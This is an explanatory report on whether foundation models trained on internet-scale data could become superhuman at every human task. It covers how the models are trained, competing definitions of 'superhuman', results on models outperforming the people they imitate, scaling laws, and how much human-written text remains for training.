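# Can foundation models trained on internet-scale data reach superhuman performance across all human tasks?

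## What the question means and how these models are trained

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, introduced the term for systems such as GPT-3. The chatbots and AI agents of 2026 run on such models. Their training starts with an enormous amount of text, pictures and recordings that people have put on the internet. Researchers still disagree about whether AI built this way can become better than people at everything people do.

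The question is hard to answer partly because current models are so uneven. Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presented easy questions that models from several companies get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Models also still fail many freelance jobs that human professionals complete.

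The mug example calls for caution, though, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had got it wrong and at least three out of four people had got it right. We therefore can't infer much from the test about how often models fail on easy questions in general. Even on these selected questions, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, while a single person, answering the original version of each question, was right 90.8% of the time. The models were weaker on consistency. When a model had to answer four versions of a question correctly, four times each, the top five succeeded on 85.8% of the questions on average. The human volunteers weren't asked to answer each question sixteen times, so there is no comparable human figure.

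### How developers train the models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of model development in order. The examples below all concern boiling water, to make the differences between stages easier to see.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. Suppose a web page contains the words "At sea level, water boils at 100 degrees Celsius". The model receives everything up to and including "degrees" and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections inside it, so that "Celsius" gets a slightly higher probability next time. This process doesn't check whether the text is true, so if the page had contained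 "90" instead of "100", training would have made "90" more probable. Training repeats these steps over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

Predicting the next word well takes more than grammar. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that it takes considerable knowledge of the world, and that this is why language models can do things nobody directly trained them to do. Pretraining produces a base model, which is awkward to use because it continues text. If someone asks it about boiling water, it may reply with another question, since the internet is full of lists of questions.

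Fine-tuning addresses this. Developers assemble a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as the request "Why does pasta take longer to cook in the mountains?" followed by a clear answer that a person wrote. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but now the text is a good answer to a request.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers instead of learning to copy a text. It might produce two replies to the pasta question, and a person marks the better one, perhaps because it explains that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude. Developers commonly use many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. This rewards answers that people like, which are often correct but sometimes just confident.

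Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks bases the reward on an automatic check instead of human opinion. For example, the model might have to write a short program that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius. An automatic test runs the program on 212 and 32 and checks that it returns 100 and 0. The model gets a reward only if both answers are right. It makes many attempts without being shown a solution, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that passed. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a machine can check the result.

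Developers add tools last. Unlike the earlier stages, giving a model a tool doesn't by itself change the model. The software around the model, called its harness, controls its input, what information is kept for later and which tools it can use. If someone asks for the boiling point of water in La Paz today, the model can write a request for the current air pressure. The harness fetches the number and adds it to the model's input, and the model can then calculate the boiling point. Developers can also let a model use tools during reinforcement learning and reward it when the final figure is right, so in practice the stages overlap.

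Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more computation in pretraining. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use, which lets a model write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. This shift matters because the concern that a model can't surpass the people it learns from is strongest at the start of training and weakest at the end. In pretraining and fine-tuning, people supply the text that the model learns to produce. In RLHF they supply a judgement, and most of us can recognise a better explanation than we could write. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, they need to supply only the problem and a way to check the answer.

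### Better than whom?

"Superhuman" has meant several things, depending on which humans a system is compared with. For example, the average person in the world can't translate a medical leaflet into Finnish at all, so a system that can produce a little Finnish already outperforms them. Beating a typical professional translator is much harder, and beating the best one alive is harder still. An even higher standard is to beat a team of translators, doctors and editors with a year to spend on the leaflet.

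People who study AI progress have set their bars all along this range. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), a survey of researchers, asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as "a typical human". The most widely used scale came from Google DeepMind a few years later. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rated AI systems on two separate dimensions. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) One dimension is performance, in five levels:

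| Level | Performance needed |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of people |

The percentiles count only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of people fluent in English. The other dimension is generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level. In 2023 Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at level 5 for its narrow task, and ChatGPT at level 1 as a general system.

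Performance and generality are separate dimensions, and a system can improve greatly on one without improving on the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a bar nearer the middle, a well-educated adult, and turns it into a score. The score covers ten areas of human thinking, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth ten points. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Later models have made those totals out of date, but the score's design still limits what it can show. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so a later model that proved a great theorem would earn no extra points. The score can therefore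 show that a system has no gaps by the standard of an educated adult, but it was not meant to show that the system is better than the best people.

That stricter comparison is hard to make. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then ranking each system against the people. A system at the 99th percentile would do at least as well as almost everyone in the sample. But a practical sample is unlikely to contain the full range of human ability. It would almost certainly leave out the world's best chess player or surgeon, and its top score is an unreliable benchmark.

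*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the most demanding standard in current use, in its description of artificial superintelligence. The system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and do it perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only technology that existed in 2010, because people get better as their tools improve, and a team without this limit could build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

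Speed complicates the question at every level. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that OpenAI's Astra model did only what he could do himself, but faster. Whether faster counts as better depends on the task, since speed matters for catching a fraudulent payment but hardly at all for writing a poem.

In the strict sense, a system is superhuman at a task when it outperforms the best humans. Many published results use a lower standard, often the typical expert, and much of the disagreement about what AI has already achieved comes from switching between the two.

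### Which tasks are "all human tasks"?

The narrowest reading of "all human tasks" covers tasks with text as both input and output, such as answering an exam question or drafting a contract. A wider reading covers everything a person can do at a computer, including work that takes weeks and depends on pictures, video and other people. A still wider reading adds physical work, such as nursing, plumbing and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

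Most definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks. Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability makes a system more general but shouldn't be required, and Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". That is reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but a question about all human tasks has to include physical ones because they make up much of what people do all day.

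Some tasks require a human. A defendant has a right to a jury of people, for example. If such tasks count, the answer to this report's question is no, however capable AI becomes. Surveys of AI researchers set them aside. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked when machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human. An earlier survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), excluded tasks that law or culture reserves for people, and asked about only 90% of economically relevant tasks.

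Even with the exclusion, "all" sets a strict standard. Morris and colleagues think it impossible to list every task a general system could do, and expect that a sensible test would require success on a very high share of its tasks, but probably not every one. Superhuman breadth, meaning superhuman performance at all human tasks, is stricter than that. A system that fell short on a single ordinary task would not have it, however well it did on the rest.

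### Four claims that people often confuse

People who argue about whether foundation models can get there are often defending or attacking different claims:

1. Pretraining alone suffices. A big enough model that had only learned to predict human-made data would reach superhuman breadth.
2. Pretraining suffices once developers add fine-tuning and RLHF.
3. Those stages suffice once developers also add large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and give the model tools.
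4. A system built around a foundation model will get there with the help of some further method, beyond those stages.

Each claim relies less on internet data than the one above it. The objection that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" applies to claim 1, but the leading companies' products depend on claim 3. Other objections apply to none of the four claims. For example, Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to consume the whole internet. He may be right, but a system that learns this inefficiently could still outperform every human at every task.

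A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates how claim 1 could be false even if claim 3 is true. It describes something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning steps answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning system compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly settled on a coffee bean. Suppose researchers found that models with pretraining alone kept failing such riddles at any size and with any amount of data. Claim 1 would then be false, but the finding wouldn't count against claim 3, because a system with the later training had solved the riddle. This one riddle doesn't prove that pretraining alone has such a limit. A larger model might solve it without reasoning steps, and the system that failed wrote like a chatbot, so it had presumably been fine-tuned too.

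Interpreting a test result also requires knowing what the test allowed. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, tools included, because that is what people actually use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model then seems smarter when someone builds a better harness around it. A success with tools is evidence for claim 3 but much weaker evidence for claims 1 and 2. Kelly and colleagues' models miscounted the mugs without tools, so we don't know whether a model that could enlarge parts of the picture would have counted them correctly.

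Claim 4 is the easiest to believe but the hardest to test. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling up, new paradigms, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. Scaling up falls under claim 3 if the training stages stay the same, and a new paradigm clearly falls under claim 4. AI that improves AI could fall under either. If a foundation model designed a successor that worked on quite different principles and outperformed everyone, internet data would have contributed to the result, but it would be hard to argue that the foundation model itself had reached superhuman performance.

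## Whether a model trained to imitate people can outperform them

Claim 1, that pretraining alone is enough, faces an objection that many people find obvious:

1. Pretraining teaches a model to match what people write.
2. A model that matched it perfectly would be exactly as good as the people who wrote it.
3. Human skill is therefore the limit, however big the model is.

Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, hold a version of this view. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predicted that AI agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. In a passage quoted in the newsletter post *DeepMind built an AI that invents*, they wrote that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but by itself "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence".

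The internet has millions of authors who disagree with each other, and it matters a lot whether a model that imitated them perfectly would be as good as the best of them or only as good as the average.

### What perfect imitation would score

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the question into mathematics. In their set-up, *k* people answer questions. The paper calls them experts, though they may be bad at it. People aren't perfectly consistent, so fᵢ(y | x) stands for the probability that expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x*. Each training example pairs a question with one expert's answer, and every expert is equally likely to supply it. The model gets unlimited data and can learn any pattern at all. Under these ideal conditions, training brings it to the average of the experts' probabilities:

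f̄(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + f₂(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)] / k

Each answer earns a reward r(x, y), say 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score R(f) of an expert or a model is the average reward it earns over the test questions. Transcendence means that the model scores higher than every one of the experts:

R(model) > max R(fᵢ)

The first result supports the objection and goes a little further. A model that gives answers with exactly the probabilities it learned never outperforms the best expert it learned from. Its probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, so its score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. If three people would score 50%, 60% and 70% on a test, a model that imitates them perfectly scores 60%, below the best of the three.

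### Why a lower temperature changes the result

Developers can adjust a model's learned probabilities by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option as often as its learned probability implies. To lower the temperature, the software usually raises every probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes likely options even likelier, and at temperatures near zero the model almost always picks the most probable one.

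Suppose a quiz asks how many bones an adult has. Each person has a 60% chance of giving the right answer, 206, and a 5% chance of giving each of eight wrong ones, such as 208 or 212. A model trained to imitate these people is right 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 95% of the time at 0.5, and practically always near zero. On a hundred questions like this, each person would get about 60 right, and the model at a temperature near zero would get 100. It can do this without being told which answers are right because it gives the most common answer, as a vote would, and people's mistakes are split among many wrong answers.

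Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always giving the most likely answer would beat the best expert. This can happen even with a single expert who knows the right answers but sometimes makes random mistakes, because the imitator leaves out the mistakes. It can also happen with specialists who each know one subject perfectly and guess at random on all the others. With ten such specialists and four possible answers to each question, the nine who are guessing spread their guesses evenly, so the one who knows the subject raises the right answer's probability to 32.5%, compared with 22.5% for each wrong answer.

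Lowering the temperature helps only if people's mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. Suppose the quiz asks for the capital of Australia, and 60% of people say Sydney, 30% say Canberra and 10% say Melbourne. The right answer is Canberra. A model that imitates these people gives it 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 20% of the time at 0.5, and almost never when the temperature is near zero. Lowering the temperature makes the model do worse than the average person here, because it repeats the most common answer, Sydney, more often.

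### A chess player that learned from weaker players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, using a database of about a billion games from the website Lichess. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, with 50 million weights each. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The training text listed each game's moves and result but not the players' ratings. The models received no board positions or rules, and a model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

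At a temperature near zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at about 1500, better than anyone in their training data. The 1500 model didn't outperform the best players in its training data.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 made it play Stockfish's top move 30% of the time instead of 23%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the theory well. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder, and since different players blunder in different ways, a vote among them would not select the blunders.

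Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because its players were too alike. They suggest that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random mistakes. If all the 1500 players fail to understand the same thing, a vote among them can't make up for it. To check this, they measured how much players' choices varied in the same position. As the explanation predicts, the choices varied most in the games of players up to 1000, less in those up to 1300, and least in those up to 1500.

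That is only modest support. The measurement covers positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, which leaves out most of the middle game, and it compares just three groups of players. All three models ended up near 1500, so another possible explanation is that a model this small can't play any better without seeing the board. A rating of 1500 is also not high. Even at its best temperature, the 1000 model should lose more games than it wins against the weakest level of Stockfish in the experiment. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as the removal of errors, and write that it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert.

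### Choosing and combining what people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways an imitator can beat its sources. One is the vote, which the paper calls "skill denoising", and the others are "skill selection" and "skill generalization". To test all three, the researchers invented a world with about 25,000 fictional people, places and other things, and 54,500 facts about them. Simulated experts, who each knew part of this world, wrote paragraphs about it, and the researchers trained small language models on the paragraphs. Because the facts were fictional, the models could only have learned them from those paragraphs.

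In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random subset of the facts and had a false belief about each of the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it stayed close to 20%, as the proof about pure imitation predicts.

Skill selection works differently because it depends on who writes about what. The proof assumed that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but people tend to write about things they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 10% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 50%. If they wrote equally often about both subjects, a model imitating them would also score 50%. But if each wrote nine-tenths of the text on their own subject, the model would score 82% with no change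 in temperature.

Abreu and colleagues found the same pattern in their invented world. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Similarly, a chatbot can name Canberra as Australia's capital even if most people would say Sydney, presumably because those who write about Australia's government usually know where it is.

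A model trained to imitate people answers questions about water like a hydrologist, because the people who write most about water tend to know the subject well. This selection fails on topics where the people who write most are the least informed. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as likely cases. For example, the model would answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

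With skill generalization, the model answers questions that none of its sources could. In the invented world, one expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another might know who governs it. Neither could say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but a model that learned from both might work it out.

There is reason to expect this from a learner biased towards simple solutions. It could memorise the answer to every two-step question separately, or store the single facts and one rule for chaining them together. The second option takes less space once there are many more two-step questions than facts. Abreu and colleagues therefore trained a model with a billion weights on the single facts plus 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's knowledge. They then asked it two-step questions that needed facts from two different experts.

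The model got 34% of them right. Guessing the most common answer of the right kind would have scored 20%, so the model had learned to combine facts, though not very well. Writing the single facts in more varied language raised its score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step, in this example Galadron Abyss, before its answer raised the score much more, to above 60%. The model had already learned almost all the single facts, so its main difficulty was combining two of them at once. Writing down the step splits the question into two, and some expert could have answered each half.

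These experiments show that the three routes can work, but their percentages don't measure how well real models do. The denoising experiment, for example, used experts whose errors were independent of each other, but real people often believe the same false things.

Cunningham distinguishes between outperforming the average person, the best single person over a whole test, and the best person on each individual question. In the legal example, the imitator scores 82% overall, far above either person's 50%, but the lawyer still does better on law, with 90% to the imitator's 82%. An imitator can easily beat people in the first two ways by removing scattered errors and combining the strengths of specialists. Cunningham argues that the third requires something more, such as combining knowledge into an answer that nobody has given, or finding a pattern in people's observations that they missed.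 When he wrote in 2023, he couldn't find a clear example of a question that a language model could answer reliably but no person could.

Superhuman breadth is close to this hardest standard. A system with it must beat the best lawyers at law and the best cryptographers at cryptography, so knowing more subjects than any one person isn't enough. Voting can still help, because good lawyers make scattered mistakes too, but not on a question that all of them get wrong in the same way. Abreu and colleagues leave a further possibility, "skill discovery", outside their framework. This would presumably mean learning to do something that none of the sources could do even in part, and new mathematics is the natural place to look for it.

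### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In pretraining, a model has to predict the next token of a particular text, which can take more ability than writing the text did. Step 1 of the objection makes matching what people write sound like copying.

Soon after the release of GPT-4, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text may require abilities its writer didn't need. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. To write the line "3233, 53, 61", someone only had to multiply 53 by 61. A model that has seen just "3233" has to work out which primes divide it, which becomes vastly harder than multiplying when the numbers are large. Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT models to manage it. A more ordinary example is the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists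 ran the experiment and wrote down what happened, but a model has to predict the result without running anything.

Much human writing records things that the writer saw but couldn't explain. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to a book about AI risk, uses the example of Tycho Brahe, a sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the position of Mars night after night without discovering the laws of its motion. A model trained to predict his notebook would do better the more accurately it predicted the position of Mars. Training would therefore strengthen any part of the model that captured the laws Brahe had missed.

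*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter post, describes doctors who write case notes about a disease that nobody understands. A weak model trained on these notes might guess that a fever follows a cough just because the two words often appear together. But the post argues that as the model's predictions get more accurate, it at some point has to learn how the disease itself behaves.

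*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner with limited computing power can pick up things that didn't go into making its data. This may seem mathematically impossible, because the process that produced the data is a perfect model of it, and no other model can predict it better on average. In Conway's Game of Life, one of the paper's examples, simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. Someone with enough time can predict the grid a thousand steps later by applying the rules a thousand times, but someone without that time has to learn about the shapes that form, how fast they move and what happens when they collide, none of which is stated in the rules.

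Finzi and colleagues then trained transformers on a similar but simpler system. Models that had to predict the final state directly at first learned more of this extra structure as the researchers increased the computation. Above a certain amount of computation, models that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, probably because they had learned the simple rule itself. The extra structure was thus a way to save computation. The experiment shows that a model can learn more than its data's source contained, but not that a model trained on human text will surpass people.

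Language models have been better than people at predicting the next token of a text for years. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the tokens of a web page one at a time, showing them the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even a model with about a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3 did better than every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

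Part of the gap came from the game itself, because tokens are often odd fragments of words. When the researchers counted only whole words, the gap was considerably smaller. Knowledge also matters. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) gives two reasons why human performance isn't an upper limit, one of which is that models train on far more text than any person could read. But a model that wins this game because it has stored more facts may still be bad at planning, as *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out.

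### Why a better predictor may still give ordinary answers

The prediction argument shows that training can reward abilities beyond those of the writers, but not that a model will acquire them. The supplement that uses the Brahe example concedes that language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that there was no reason to think current designs could ever become such good predictors, given realistic limits on their size and data.

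Another commenter disputed Yudkowsky's statement that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", arguing that human brains also predict what they will see and hear, and that doing so perfectly would be just as hard. Yudkowsky agreed that his statement would be false if it compared perfect performance at the two tasks. He said he was rebutting the narrower claim that a model which only has to imitate people has no use for abilities that people lack. The example of the prime numbers is enough to refute that claim, but it doesn't show how far any real model will get.

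Even if training produces the ability, it may not appear in the model's answers. GPT-2, an early language model, predicted text better than people did but wrote less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that the two tasks are very different, because a predictor has to estimate the chances of everything that might plausibly come next, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense, while a writer needs only one good continuation.

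A commenter on Yudkowsky's post credits the AI researcher Yann LeCun with another objection, which concerns long answers. During pretraining, a model always continues text that people wrote, but when it writes an answer, it continues its own text. If it wrongly writes that a queen has been captured in a chess game, it may go on as if that were true and make worse and worse mistakes. Another commenter replied that people also make such slips and go back to fix them. The objection therefore depends on how well a model can detect and correct its own errors, which ChatGPT did poorly in the chess games the commenters described in 2023.

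The most basic problem is that a perfect predictor of people would also predict their mistakes. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their errors and makes the same errors when she plays them. She may be much more capable than her character, but her performance shows only the character's ability. The prediction argument is therefore compatible with Zhang and colleagues' proof. A model could need superhuman ability to learn the exact probabilities of human answers, but if it answered with those probabilities, its answers would still be only as good as the average person's.

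Cunningham uses a hypothetical example to show how much a model's answer could depend on the wording of a request. Suppose a model has found a pattern in the movements of Venus that no astronomer knows about. If someone asks it where Venus will be on June 16, it would likely repeat the mistake an astronomer would make. If the prompt instead reads "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the most likely continuation is the planet's actual position, so the model would use the pattern. Few tasks have a prompt that works this well. Reinforcement learning is a more general way to bring out a hidden ability, because it can reward the right answer whether or not a person would have given it.

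## What scaling laws predict and whether the data will last

How much hidden ability a model could have depends on how well it predicts, which developers can forecast surprisingly well using scaling laws. Developers fit these formulas to small training runs and then extend them to larger ones. The formulas estimate a model's average prediction error from its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it. They don't estimate its score on any particular task, and their forecasts for larger runs depend on developers finding more data.

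### How prediction error falls with size and data

Researchers call the prediction error the loss. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if p is 50% and zero if p is 100%. A model's loss is the average loss per token over a large amount of text.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Each doubling of the number of weights reduced the loss by about 5%, for small and large models alike, as long as there was enough data. The models were trained on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. On books and Wikipedia, their loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell at the same pace. The researchers concluded that developers with more computation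 should use most of it to train bigger models and only a little to train on more data.

Developers did so for about two years. Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow at the same rate. Their result differed partly because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same training schedule for every model, and so underestimated how well a model could do after a short run. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their finding by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, a quarter as many as an earlier model called Gopher, on about four times as much data. The two models took the same amount of computation to train, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests.

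Their formula for the loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text to learn them from. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their training runs.

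The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in the paper, by reading the position and colour of each dot, and fitted the formula again. The original constants didn't match the dots, and one of the lead researchers on the Chinchilla paper confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

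L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.974. Ten times as much data would reduce the last term from 0.075 to 0.032 and the total by about 2%, to 1.931. The typical probability the model assigns to the right token would rise from 13.9% to 14.5%, and it could never exceed 16.2%, however many weights and tokens the developers used. A second tenfold increase in data would lower the loss by only another 0.018.

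These numbers aren't exact. With the original constants, the gain from the first tenfold increase would be 0.068 instead of 0.043. The constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) fitted the formula to models trained on a different collection of web pages and found an E of 1.87. The general pattern has held up much better. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) trained four models with 3.7 to 36 billion weights on the same 22 trillion tokens, and their loss curves were nearly identical after rescaling.

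No term in the formula represents human skill. E is a property of text, and language models became better than people at predicting text years ago without becoming better at most other things. So we can't use the formula to predict how much lower the loss must go before a model outperforms the best lawyers, or whether it ever would. The formula also covers only pretraining, and reinforcement learning needs its own scaling curves.

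### Lower error and sudden abilities

The loss is an average over all tokens, so a comma counts as much as the key step in a proof. A small change in the average can therefore accompany a large change in performance on one task and none on another. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a training method that lowered a model's loss from 3.347 to 3.317, less than 1%. The model's score rose by 10.2 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and by 2.2 points on SciQ, a test of science questions. It didn't improve on two of the eight measures.

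Researchers call an ability emergent if it seems to be missing from small models and then appears in larger ones. A common example is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of language models, still lists the origin of such abilities among the field's unsolved problems. This matters for whether models can become superhuman at every task, because if abilities do arrive without warning, a model's failure at some task today is weak evidence that a model ten times its size would fail too. Nobody could promise that the larger model would succeed, either.

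One explanation is that the suddenness comes from how people score the task. If a calculation has ten steps that must all be right, and mistakes in different steps are independent, a model that gets each step right half the time will get the whole calculation right 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Someone who scored only the final answers would see almost no success and then a leap, which they could have predicted by scoring the individual steps, where the model had been improving steadily.

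Scoring probably doesn't explain every sudden leap. The models that Finzi and colleagues trained improved suddenly when they seemed to have learned the simple rule behind their data. A model might well improve gradually until it finds a general rule, and then very quickly. Even where scoring does explain a leap, the leap can matter in practice, since a program with one serious bug may be no more useful than one with five.

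Developers now forecast test scores as well as loss. The K2 Team chose its mixture of training data by predicting how full-sized models would score on benchmarks. Such forecasts presumably work best for abilities that small models already have to some degree, because otherwise the small models' scores show no trend to extend.

### Why more data keeps helping

Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues measured the exponents in their formulas but couldn't derive them. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent for data from two properties of the text.

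The first property is how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance. "Dragon" makes "fire" much more likely in the same sentence but only a little more likely a page later. The strength of the connection between tokens n apart falls roughly as n^(−c). The second property is how much a longer context helps. Someone who has read only the last n tokens is less sure of the next one than someone who has read everything before it, and this extra uncertainty falls roughly as n^(−g).

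A model can learn a connection only if it stands out from coincidence. In a training set of P tokens, coincidences look like connections with a strength of about 1/√P. The model can therefore use context up to the distance where n^(−c) = 1/√P, which is n = P^(1/(2c)). If it learns nearly everything within that distance, the loss that more data could still remove is the uncertainty left at that distance:

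L − E ∝ P^(−g/(2c))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured c = 0.88 and g = 0.325 in a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. They then trained transformers on increasingly large parts of each collection, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rates, though they hadn't adjusted anything to make it fit. For the stories, ten times as much data should let a model use about 3.7 times as much context and remove about a third of the avoidable loss.

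If this is right, scaling works because text has patterns at every distance, and the long-range ones are so faint that detecting them takes a great deal of text. That would explain why improvement is smooth and why each step takes more data than the last. A better transformer then couldn't change the exponent much, although Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether a very different kind of learner could. Their experiments reached distances of only a few tens of tokens, about a few sentences, whereas the largest models can take in more than 100,000 tokens at once. We don't know whether the same process can teach a model how the parts of a long proof fit together.

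### How much human text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, predicted that developers would use up the supply of high-quality text by 2024. They estimated this supply at about 10 trillion tokens, which proved far too low. Other researchers found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages can outperform those trained on curated collections such as books and scientific papers, and that a model can train on the same text several times with little harm.

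Villalobos and colleagues published a new forecast in June 2024. They started from about 510 trillion tokens on the web pages that search engines index, assumed that between 10% and 40% of this was good enough to train on, and allowed for repetition. This gave the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets then had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4 times a year. On that trend, developers would be using the entire supply sometime between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate.

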